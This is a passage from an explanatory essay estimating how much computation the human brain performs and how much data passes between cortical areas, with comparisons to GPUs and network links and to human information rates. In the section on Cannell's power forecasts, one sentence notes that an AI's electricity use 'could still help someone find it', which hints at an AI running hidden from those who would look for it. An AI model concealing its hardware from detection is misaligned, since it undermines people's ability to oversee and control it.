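Carlsmith treats the two networks as only weak evidence for high numbers. Much of their computation comes from choices the researchers made for other reasons. The salamander network spends most of its computation on its first layer, which processes the image for all the cells. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells, and at that size the network uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the figure Carlsmith uses. Nobody has built a version for a whole retina, so nobody knows how many cells can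 share one first layer. Researchers also haven't established how large a network has to be to reach a given accuracy, or how much accuracy matters to the animal.

A comparison with image recognition also suggests that the networks are larger than necessary. EfficientNet-B2, a program that identifies the main object in a photograph, takes in about 150,000 numbers per image and needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. The salamander network takes in only 2,500 numbers, in black and white, but needs twice as much computation. EfficientNet-B2 probably also has to do a fair part of the retina's work, such as finding edges, to identify the object.

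The two networks also don't adapt to changes in brightness, and they were trained on only a narrow range of images. Human retinas may differ from a salamander's too. A complete model could therefore need more computation than these networks do, even if an efficient one would need less.

All of these estimates assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per neuron, gram or watt as the retina. Moravec thinks the rest probably does less, because vision is so important to survival that evolution has perfected the retina more than most tissue. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it isn't particularly simplistic compared with other circuits. But signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops, and the retina probably changes much less with experience. The difference in learning matters most here, because an AI that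 can't learn new fields wouldn't be human-level.

### From image recognition to the visual cortex

A separate estimate can start from EfficientNet-B2, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right category 95% of the time, about as often as a trained person's do. People can recognise about ten images per second, and running EfficientNet-B2 at that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this figure up to the whole brain requires knowing what fraction of the brain does the same job, which is hard to determine.

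Such programs do resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Networks trained only to classify images can predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and they do about as well in a later visual area. Researchers have also used a network to design images that made certain neurons in a monkey's brain fire faster than they do naturally.

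But these areas also do other things. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's movements. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in V1 of monkeys. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and in that half it explained 28% on average. If networks can predict half of that variation, they account for about 7% of what V1 was doing (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5).

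V1 holds perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole perhaps 1% to 10%. Carlsmith guesses what share of this tissue's capacity goes to image classification, then guesses how much more computation the program would need to classify images as well as a person really can:

| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
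|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 only | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The program would need more computation to match human vision, because its 95% score overstates its ability. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of more varied photographs, their accuracy fell by 40 to 45%. A larger program that does better on ObjectNet, though still imperfectly, uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. People can also distinguish far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and can even recognize a particular mug. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

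The share of the cortex may not be meaningful. Carlsmith compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow does something that horses also do, but no percentage describes the overlap. The estimates also depend on the choice of task. A program that finds and outlines every object in a photograph uses about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, so starting from that task could raise the estimates by a few powers of ten.

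Carlsmith still takes the calculation as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low. A figure much above 10^17 would imply that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to do 1% of V1's work, which seems unlikely for a program this good at recognising objects.

Estimates based on other tasks are lower. Eric Drexler estimated 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain from a speech recognition program and 10^13 from a translation program, and Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^14 from a program that works out where a sound comes from. Each estimate depends on a guess that the task uses 0.1% or 1% of the brain. Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

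### Landauer's principle and the brain's 20 watts

Physics can set an upper limit on the brain's computation even if we don't know what any part of the brain does. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 in both cases. Two possible states have become one, so the cell is more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the machine must release heat, which adds disorder to its surroundings. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that erasing one bit takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

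The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, at a temperature of 310 kelvin:

- Energy per erased bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3 × 10^-21 joules
- Erasures per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21

By rough estimates, 40% of those 20 watts goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins and lipids, rather than to signalling. Subtracting it would reduce the result by less than half, which hardly matters here.

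A FLOP normally erases bits too. An 8-bit multiplication takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine keeps a copy of an input. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could therefore do at most 9 × 10^20 of these multiplications per second. Practical circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. The most efficient current design for a digital multiplier erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

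These numbers are upper bounds because no practical computer comes near the efficiency they are based on. Nvidia's V100 chip uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each FLOP. The brain doesn't seem close to the limit either, since a typical spike in the cortex uses more than 10 billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit, and mentions biological systems that move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

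Jared Kaplan, another physicist, compared the calculation to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election, according to Open Philanthropy's notes from a conversation with him. He still finds such a ceiling useful for answering people who think that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a very detailed simulation of its biology. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that tracking the small molecules in every cell would take 10^25 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the ceiling. Carlsmith's figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, derived from Beniaguev's simulated neuron, is just below the ceiling.

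### The gap between erasures and FLOP

Carlsmith doesn't regard even the upper bound as certain, because Landauer's principle limits erasures, not computation. A machine that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 has lost information. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5, so it has erased nothing. In theory, any computation can be done in this reversible way with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. So a brain that erased few bits could still do work that would take a conventional computer an enormous number of FLOP.

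Carlsmith uses a bridge to illustrate the problem. Suppose each brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge across the same river contains no more than 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, we can't infer from the amount of mortar how many bricks a new bridge would need.

Converting bit erasures to FLOP requires arguing that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. Kaplan and Riedel both seemed to expect this. Riedel's reason is that the brain discards vast amounts of information, for example when it reduces the light from trillions of photons to a decision about which way to dodge a rock. But Paul Christiano pointed out that if reversible operations were available to evolution, brains might have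 relied on them from the start.

Carlsmith finds a different argument stronger. Reversible computing needs extremely delicate hardware that wastes almost no energy, whereas the brain is warm and noisy and depends on drifting molecules. The brain's main fuel is ATP, and each ATP molecule releases about 36 times the Landauer minimum when it breaks down. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. If so, since 20 watts can supply about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, the brain could do the equivalent of at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

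This argument estimates FLOP directly from energy, without using Landauer's principle. Its ceiling is lower and more believable, but only because it relies on an expert's judgement of what biology can do with a molecule of fuel. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because several physicists were confident in claims like these.

### Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limits

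Jacob Cannell, who raised the earlier objection about memory, disputes this picture of a wasteful brain. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for a machine of its size. DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, quotes Cannell's criticism of Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain falls short of those limits by a factor of about a million.

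Cannell argues that the Landauer minimum applies only to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. A fast and reliable switch needs up to about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much. He argues that an ordinary wire, or an axon, must use about that much energy per bit for every nanometre the bit travels. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of wiring carrying perhaps 10 bits per second, which comes to about 1 watt. If a synapse multiplies with 8-bit precision by letting charged particles through a membrane, it needs about 100,000 of them to keep random noise low enough, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so the brain could not do the same work with much less energy.

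This is why a spike can look wasteful to one person and efficient to another. It uses billions of times the Landauer minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit. But a spike may travel a millimetre, which is a million nanometres, and Cannell cites an estimate by Ralph Merkle that works out at only about twice the Landauer minimum for each nanometre. The laws of thermodynamics don't set a minimum energy per nanometre, however, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. Cannell accepts that light or superconducting wires could avoid this energy use, but he considers light too bulky for short distances and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. His limits therefore apply to one familiar kind of machine. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it fell back on exotic reversible computers.

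Shrinking the brain could also save a smaller amount of energy, since shorter wires use less, but Cannell argues that a smaller brain would overheat. A brain a tenth as wide that gave off the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert thinks the brain uses so much energy that we should presume it is highly optimised for thermodynamic efficiency. But he also told Carlsmith that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and that estimates of the brain's computation based on Landauer's principle will probably be far too high. These views are compatible, because the brain could be as efficient as evolution could make it from cells and still use far more energy than physics requires.

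Even if Cannell is right, it matters little for whether someone could run a human-level AI, because a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A commenter on the prize announcement doubted his analysis of wiring but didn't think it worth arguing about, and gave the example of a server that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain for the same performance. Such a server would draw 20 kilowatts, as much as 44 RTX 4090s at full power, and would cost $2 an hour in electricity at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell himself expects each AI to need about a kilowatt or less on 2021 graphics chips, if about a thousand AIs share about a thousand chips.

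He expects conventional graphics chips to become only about three times more energy-efficient before reaching their limits. If so, an AI that needs 45 kilowatts today would still need about 15 kilowatts on the best possible conventional chips, and its electricity use could still help someone find it. But he expects chips designed more like brains to eventually bring that down to about 10 watts.

The brain's energy use is also a poor measure of how much it computes, because much of that energy goes to sending signals and keeping neurons ready to send them. Lennie estimated that in the cortex, 28% goes to maintaining neurons' resting voltage, 13% to sending spikes, and 13% to pumping ions back afterwards. Cannell would reply that computer chips also use most of their energy sending signals along wires. That makes it fair to compare the power used by brains and chips, but it doesn't show how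 many FLOP would be needed to replace the brain's signals.

Cannell estimates the brain's operations per second by counting synapses. He takes about 2 × 10^14 of them, each active about once every two seconds, and allows 1 to 10 operations each time, which gives 10^14 to 10^15. He criticises Carlsmith's range as needlessly wide and argues that energy limits rule out a figure much higher than his own. On his figures, one 8-bit multiplication at a synapse takes at least 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, so 20 watts could power about 10^16 per second. That ceiling is far lower than Landauer's, but it holds only if synapses compute by 8-bit multiplication, and an energy limit was supposed to avoid such assumptions about how the brain works.

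### How the results compare

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Moravec's retina, scaled in different ways | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Image recognition and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.01 to 300 |
| Networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10 to 100,000 |
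| ATP ceiling, at ten molecules per FLOP | at most 2 × 10^19 | at most 20,000 |
| Landauer ceiling, at one FLOP per erased bit | at most 7 × 10^21 | at most 7 million |

The estimate from the visual cortex covers almost the same range as the one from spikes. The two methods use different evidence, since image recognition programs are not based on firing rates. But their agreement means less than it seems to, because Carlsmith had to guess both the share of the cortex and the extra computation, and other equally reasonable guesses would have changed the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

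Moravec's estimate is more independent because it starts from programs that engineers wrote to make robots see. Scaling it up by synapses makes it somewhat less independent, because that relies on the same uncertain synapse count. The high figures from retinal networks and from Beniaguev's simulated neuron both come from large networks that researchers trained to imitate cells closely, without looking for the smallest network that would do. If such networks are generally oversized, both sets of figures are too high for the same reason. Researchers could test this by shrinking the retinal networks until their predictions got worse.

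The upper limits based on energy use depend least on theories of what neurons do, so they would still be useful if counting spikes turned out to be the wrong way to measure the brain's computation. They make it unlikely that a human-level AI must simulate the brain molecule by molecule, but they are much too high to show whether it would need one graphics card or a building full of them.

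## How much information travels between regions of the cortex

An AI too large for one chip has to run on several chips that exchange data. The brain offers some evidence of how much data they would need to exchange, because areas of the cortex do different jobs and signal to each other along axons that researchers can roughly count. A system organised like the brain might run on gaming PCs joined by ordinary network cables if those axons carry little information, but it would need the fast links used between data-centre chips if they carry a great deal.

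### Counting the axons

Diffusion MRI, a scan that tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, shows which areas of a living brain connect and the relative strength of those connections. It can't count axons. Software traces paths called streamlines through the scan, but the number of streamlines depends on the scan's resolution.

Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, worked out how many axons each streamline stands for. They used the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Almost every axon that enters it on one side comes out on the other, and anatomists can slice across it and count the axons under an electron microscope. Rosen and Halgren had scans of 1,065 people and a map that divides the cortex into 360 areas, 180 in each hemisphere. For the average person, the conversion went as follows:

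- Axons in the callosum: 370,000 per square millimetre × 689 square millimetres = 2.6 × 10^8
- Streamlines through the callosum: 1.25 × 10^8
- Axons per streamline: about 2

Applying this factor to every pair of areas gives 2.43 × 10^9 axons between areas in total. The cortex has about 11.5 × 10^9 pyramidal cells, the main source of such axons, so fewer than 22% of them send an axon out of their own area. About half of the axons go only to an adjacent area, so fewer than 11% of pyramidal cells reach any further. The median pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 axons, and the median pair in opposite hemispheres shares about 1,300. For comparison, an average area contains about 45 million neurons.

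Even areas that work closely together have few axons running directly between them. Rosen and Halgren estimate that about 58,000 axons connect the cores of Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the classic language regions. That is fewer than two for each word that an average university student knows. Thick tracts run between the two regions, but only about 1% to 5% of the axons in the middle of these tracts run the whole way. The rest start or end partway along. *The modular nature of long-association pathways in the human brain* (Maffei, Celestine and colleagues, 2026) cites anatomical studies of people and monkeys that found the same mixture of short and long axons in such tracts.

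The white matter, the tissue under the cortex that consists largely of axons, provides a check on the total. Rosen and Halgren multiplied the length of each connection by the total cross-sectional area of its axons, and found that the axons would fill about 96% of the white matter. More axons would hardly fit unless they are thinner than assumed. Rosen and Halgren also simulated the scans missing up to half of the shorter axons, which would then have to be packed twice as tightly to fit. The median rose by only about 36%.

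A second set of streamlines, which other researchers had traced by a different method in 972 of the same people, gave lower counts:

| | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Axons in the corpus callosum | 2.6 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| All axons between areas | 2.43 × 10^9 | 8.4 × 10^8 |
| Median pair in the same hemisphere | 6,200 | 1,100 |
| Median pair in opposite hemispheres | 1,300 | 130 |

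The second method probably misses many axons. Its count for the corpus callosum is about half the 200 to 250 million fibres that AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* gives. Rosen and Halgren think their counts for individual pairs of regions are probably right to within a factor of ten.

In *The highways and byways of the brain*, a commentary on the study, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) write that the counts suggest "a few precarious footpaths" between most areas, where people had expected multilane highways. They warn that a conversion factor from the callosum, where axons are neatly arranged, may not hold in less orderly tissue. Turschak, Yu and colleagues (2026) support this warning in *Heterogeneity of white-matter organization in the human brain*, which reports tight bundles in the callosum but mostly loose meshworks just below the cortex.

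Differences in fibre thickness seem too small to matter much. In *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) measured about 400,000 fibres under an electron microscope. Including their insulation, fibres in the callosum had a median diameter of 1.19 micrometres, compared with 0.94 for those just below the cortex, so about 1.6 times as many of the thinner fibres would fit in the same space.

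The count has a bigger gap for the short, U-shaped fibres that connect nearby patches of cortex, because diffusion MRI detects them poorly. Rosen and Halgren think these fibres take up around 95% of the surface where the cortex meets the white matter. Many of them may cross from one area into the next, so traffic between neighbouring areas could be well above the estimate. But even if every pyramidal cell in the cortex sent an axon to another area, the total would be less than five times the estimate.

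### From axons to bits

The information an axon can carry depends on how often it fires and how precisely the receiving cells can tell when. Suppose it fires once per second on average, and the timing matters only to the nearest 10 milliseconds. Each second then has 100 time slots, and each slot has a 1% chance of containing a spike. The most information a slot can carry on average is:

−0.01 × log2(0.01) − 0.99 × log2(0.99) = 0.081 bits

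A hundred slots carry about 8 bits per second. Picking out one slot in a hundred takes 6.6 of those bits, and the silent slots supply the rest. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, calculated how a neuron should operate to get the most information from its energy, which implied a similar figure of a little over 7 bits per second.

Multiplying 8 bits per second by the number of axons gives:

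- Corpus callosum: 2.1 gigabits per second
- All axons between areas: 20 gigabits per second
- Median pair in the same hemisphere: 50 kilobits per second
- Median pair in opposite hemispheres: 10 kilobits per second

The median pair of cortical regions in the same hemisphere could therefore exchange information about as fast as a late-1990s dial-up modem. The cores of Broca's and Wernicke's areas could exchange about half a megabit per second.

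These figures are maximums for the assumed firing rate and precision. Real axons carry less information if their spikes are predictable or include random noise, or if neighbouring axons repeat each other's signals. Some axons also branch to more than one area, as *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* describes, and all the branches carry the same spikes.

Other assumptions could raise the numbers. The cells that send long axons may fire more often than the cortical average, which Lennie put below one spike per second. Some signals may also depend on timing finer than 10 milliseconds. Rockland and Rushmore (2026), in *Cortical white matter*, object to treating axons as passive wires at all, since they take part in processes of their own. The table shows how much the firing rate and the precision matter:

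| Spikes per second | Timing precision | Bits per second per axon | Callosum | All axons between areas | Median pair, same hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 ms | 1.1 | 0.3 Gbit/s | 2.8 Gbit/s | 7 kbit/s |
| 1 | 10 ms | 8.1 | 2.1 Gbit/s | 20 Gbit/s | 50 kbit/s |
| 1 | 1 ms | 11 | 3 Gbit/s | 28 Gbit/s | 71 kbit/s |
| 10 | 10 ms | 47 | 12 Gbit/s | 110 Gbit/s | 290 kbit/s |
| 10 | 1 ms | 81 | 21 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s | 500 kbit/s |

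The amount of information depends much more on how often neurons fire than on how precisely their spikes are timed. Timing spikes ten times more precisely adds at most about 3 bits per spike, which is the information needed to specify which of ten smaller time slots the spike fell in.

All of these rates are low by the standards of computer hardware. The next table compares them with the speeds of a common home network, PCIe (the standard slot that connects an RTX 4090 to the rest of a PC) and NVLink (which connects H100s directly to each other). The speeds are for both directions combined, since axons in the callosum also run both ways.

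| Link | Speed | Compared with the callosum (2.1 Gbit/s) | Compared with all axons between areas (20 Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit home network | 2 Gbit/s | about the same | a tenth |
| PCIe (RTX 4090) | 512 Gbit/s | 240 times | 26 times |
| NVLink (H100) | 7,200 Gbit/s | 3,400 times | 370 times |

A real program would need more bandwidth than the theoretical minimum. The simplest way to report a spike is to send the number of the neuron that fired, which takes 5 bytes if all 16 billion neurons in the cortex are numbered. At one spike per second per neuron, traffic through the callosum then rises to 10 gigabits per second, and traffic between all areas to 97 gigabits per second. A gigabit network could no longer connect the two hemispheres at full speed, but a PCIe slot would still have about fifty times the capacity needed to connect them.

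### Why counting synapses gives a much larger number

AI Impacts measured the brain's communication in a way that makes it look far more demanding. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, comes from Graph 500, a benchmark for supercomputers. The computer builds a huge random network of points and links, starts from one point and works outwards along the links. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counts one traversal each time a spike reaches a synapse:

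1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The top computer in November 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just inside the brain's range. AI Impacts estimated that renting enough hardware to match the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour at the prices of the time.

At one spike per second per neuron, spikes arrive at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses each second, but the axons between areas carry only 2.4 × 10^9 spikes, roughly 100,000 times fewer. Part of the gap arises because the brain has about 35 times as many neurons as axons between areas. The rest arises because TEPS counts each spike once for every synapse it reaches, which is 2,000 to 4,000 times for an average neuron.

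When a neuron fires, a computer can send one message between chips identifying that neuron, rather than sending the spike thousands of times. The receiving chip can then look up the targets in its own memory. Similarly, a single axon can cross the white matter and branch at the far end. A large TEPS figure therefore mostly reflects work inside each chip, which is limited by how fast the chip can read its memory.

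AI Impacts' TEPS estimate multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation does the same, then multiplies by FLOP per spike. An error in the synapse count or the firing rate would therefore make both estimates wrong, although AI Impacts presents TEPS as a fairly independent complement to estimates of computation.

The benchmark's random networks are also connected differently from a brain. AI Impacts later estimated that short, local fibres make up about 80% of the brain's 850,000 kilometres of wiring, and noted that the benchmark may not represent the brain's pattern of connections very well. A random network is especially hard to split over several chips, because each link is as likely to lead to a distant part of the network as to a nearby one. Most links in the brain are local, so each chip simulating part of it could handle most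 of its traffic internally.

### The energy the brain spends on signals

The brain spends a lot of energy on communication. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that communication limits what the brain can do, since otherwise the brain would have evolved to use that energy for something else. A computer of similar ability might also be limited by communication, though AI Impacts notes that a different design might have a different limit.

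Levy and Calvert's energy audit supports the claim that sending signals takes a lot of energy. In their 2020 version, computation in the cortex takes 0.2 watts and long-distance communication over 20 times as much. Their 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, revises these figures to 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. Most of the brain's 20 watts goes to neither. The ratio depends heavily on how they separate communication from computation, because they count the energy used by spikes as communication, and spikes are also part of how neurons compute.

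Communication can use a lot of energy without carrying much information. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons sends 7 bits per second, 3.5 watts is about 30 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers in a chip may take 0.02 picojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1,300, or 20 per bit. So the brain could use most of its signalling energy on communication and still send only a few gigabits per second between its hemispheres.

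The links are so narrow partly because long axons take up space and energy, and signals would take longer to cross a bigger brain. Rosen and Halgren calculate that connecting every neuron in each area to every neuron in the others would take about 10^11 times as many axons as they found. Narrow links are enough for human intelligence, but perhaps only because evolution produced an unusual design. An engineer with fast links can use a simpler design that sends more data.

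### Signals that take several steps

Two areas with few direct axons between them can still exchange information through the areas in between. The hippocampus, which helps form and recall memories, seems to have fewer than 10 axons per square millimetre to or from part of the prefrontal cortex, where each square millimetre contains about 92,000 neurons. Yet researchers consider the exchange between the two crucial for recalling the context of a memory, so Rosen and Halgren conclude that the signals probably pass through other cells on the way. The review *The cost of language* likewise concludes from the scarcity of long axons that cortical signals spread mainly between or along neighbouring regions.

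Two areas could exchange more than 50 kilobits per second if other areas relayed signals between them, because a message could take dozens of routes at once. But relayed signals use the same axons as other signals, so they can't raise the total for the whole cortex above 20 gigabits per second. Relayed signals between the two halves of the cortex would also still depend on the callosum, which carries about 99% of the axons connecting them. Signals could pass through structures below the cortex instead, but Rosen and Halgren point out that the main ones have less than 1% as many neurons as the cortex, so their capacity is probably small.

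Hilgetag and Zikopoulos doubt that signals simply spread through the whole network, because the few that arrived from far away would be lost among the local ones. They suggest that the brain amplifies the distant signals. A long axon may belong to an unusually large neuron, form several strong synapses, or end close to the receiving neuron's cell body, where it has more effect. Local circuits can then boost the signal. Only about 5% of the synapses in the input layer of a monkey's primary visual cortex come from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, but they strongly influence how the cells fire. Amplification can increase a signal's effect without adding to the information the axon carried.

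Signals also take time to travel between regions. Ruthig and colleagues estimate a median speed of 3.4 metres per second in the callosum and 2.7 in the shorter fibres. At those speeds, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 4 centimetres from the motor cortex to the neighbouring area for touch, and about 30 to cover 10 centimetres of callosum. A wired home network usually delivers a message in under a millisecond. Light in a glass cable covers about 6,000 kilometres in 30 milliseconds, so even machines in different cities could communicate with as little delay as the callosum, though not always with as much bandwidth.

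This allowance shrinks if the system runs faster than a person. At ten times human speed, the two hemispheres would have to exchange 21 gigabits per second with a delay of 3 milliseconds.

### What narrow links allow

Nathan Helm-Burger, who studied neuroscience and worked in machine learning before turning to AI safety, has pointed to these "surprisingly narrow informational bottlenecks". In the summary of a talk for the Foresight Institute, he describes a brain made of modules, some with shifting boundaries and others with fixed bottlenecks between them. He wants to build AI models with the same structure because people could more easily learn what each part does and steer the model.

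A cortical area that sends 6,200 axons to another area can't pass on the activity of all its 45 million neurons, so it must send something like a summary. If an AI worked this way, each chip could do most of its work alone and exchange only summaries with the others.

Because the links between cortical areas are narrow, machines that each simulate one area could communicate over a home network rather than a data centre's. An area receives about 6.8 million axons from other areas on average. If every neuron fires once per second and each spike takes a 5-byte message, a machine simulating such an area would receive 0.27 gigabits per second, which a gigabit network can handle. If every neuron had targets in every area, each machine would have to receive the spikes of all 16 billion neurons, or 650 gigabits per second, about two and a half times what an RTX 4090's slot can take in.

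The limited number of axons between areas doesn't reduce the total amount of work, however. A computer would still have to store and update the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. If each neuron in an average area has 7,000 synapses and each synapse takes one byte, the area needs 320 GB of memory, or 14 RTX 4090s. The whole cortex would need about 5,000 cards, which would draw 2.3 megawatts at full power. A more compact program could need far fewer, but the number of axons between areas is no reason to expect one.

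The links between cards can handle the traffic even when one cortical area is spread across several cards. With 14 cards, nearly every spike has to reach the other 13, so each card sends and receives about 1.7 gigabits per second. That is too much for a gigabit network but less than 1% of what each card's PCIe slot can carry. The cards would have to sit in the same few machines or share a faster network, which anyone can buy.

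This applies only to an AI organised like the brain. A densely connected system with the same ability would still need fast links between chips, even if the brain's regions exchange little information. Training could also need far more communication than running the system, if the chips have to synchronise updates to shared parameters.

### Links as a barrier to simulating a brain

Large simulations are less encouraging than the arithmetic. In *CerebroSim*, the human-sized simulation, each processor node has network links of 1.6 terabits per second, about six times as fast in each direction as an RTX 4090's slot. Even so, communication needed special software, because each process sends tiny messages to about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues estimate that sending these messages one by one would use only about 4% of the network's capacity.

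Their software packs many small messages into larger ones and makes use of the brain's signal delays. If a spike isn't due to arrive until many time steps later, the computer can send it while calculating something else. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than the standard method of sending every process's spikes to all the others. Most communication then took place during computation, and when they spread the whole-brain model over four times as many nodes, it ran at 94% of the ideal speed. A model of half the brain on the full set of nodes reached only 71%, because each node had too little computation to fill the time it spent communicating.

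This suggests that using many small processors makes the links a bigger problem. *CerebroSim* ran as almost 300,000 separate processes, so a single area of the cortex was spread over hundreds of them. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) likewise reports that using more graphics chips led to more traffic and more time spent on communication. In a model with 15 billion neurons on 1,000 chips, taking the brain's structure into account when dividing up the neurons made the simulation more efficient. Communication should be less of a problem for a system that fits on a few dozen large chips than for either of these.

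*The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint from March 2026, goes further and calls communication one of three barriers to simulating a brain on ordinary chips, alongside memory speed and energy. If a network of N neurons fills a three-dimensional space, as in the brain, the number of connections that can cross the middle grows with N^(2/3). On a flat chip it grows only with N^(1/2), so each connection across the middle must carry N^(1/6) times as much traffic. The preprint multiplies this by the 7,000 synapses of an average neuron and gets an overhead of 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron at each time step.

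The preprint overstates the overhead tenfold by using 660 for N^(1/6), which is about 66 for 86 billion neurons. The calculation also shouldn't include the factor of 7,000, because a spike needs to cross the middle only once and can branch on the other side. And the formula describes how traffic grows with N, not how many connections actually cross, which researchers can estimate directly. About 260 million axons run between the hemispheres, and a single PCIe slot can carry their traffic.

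*The Dimensionality Gap* also concludes that brute force would take 10,000 to a million graphics chips and several megawatts. These figures are high partly because the paper assumes an H100 performs 10^13 operations per second, about a hundredth of its real speed at 16 bits. The paper's argument about memory speed is stronger. Chips can read their own memory only so fast, and narrow links between cortical areas do not ease that limit.

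## How fast people take in and act on information

The two halves of the cortex may exchange gigabits per second, but a person acts on far less information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about 10^9 bits per second. Such slow thought might suggest that a thinking machine needs very little hardware.

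### From keystrokes to bits

Zheng and Meister measure a person's information rate by asking how many different things the person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. An action with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so a predictable action carries almost none. The measured rate depends on how finely an observer records the movements, since measuring a finger's position in micrometres distinguishes more possible actions than measuring it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister therefore give the person a task and count only the differences that matter for it. For example, they count which key the person presses but ignore a millisecond's difference in timing.

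For a fast typist copying a manuscript, the calculation is:

- Keystrokes: 120 words per minute × 5 characters ÷ 60 = 10 per second
- Information: 10 keystrokes × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

When someone types English text, each keystroke adds only about one bit of information on average. A free choice among 32 keys would add five, but a reader can often guess the next letter of English. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

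People take in information slowly even when they hardly need to move, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record in 2023 after inspecting the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65 (Zheng and Meister misprint the exponent as 16, but their 65 bits are right). Cherry therefore took in 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

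Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from almost a century of experiments and competition records:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
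| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
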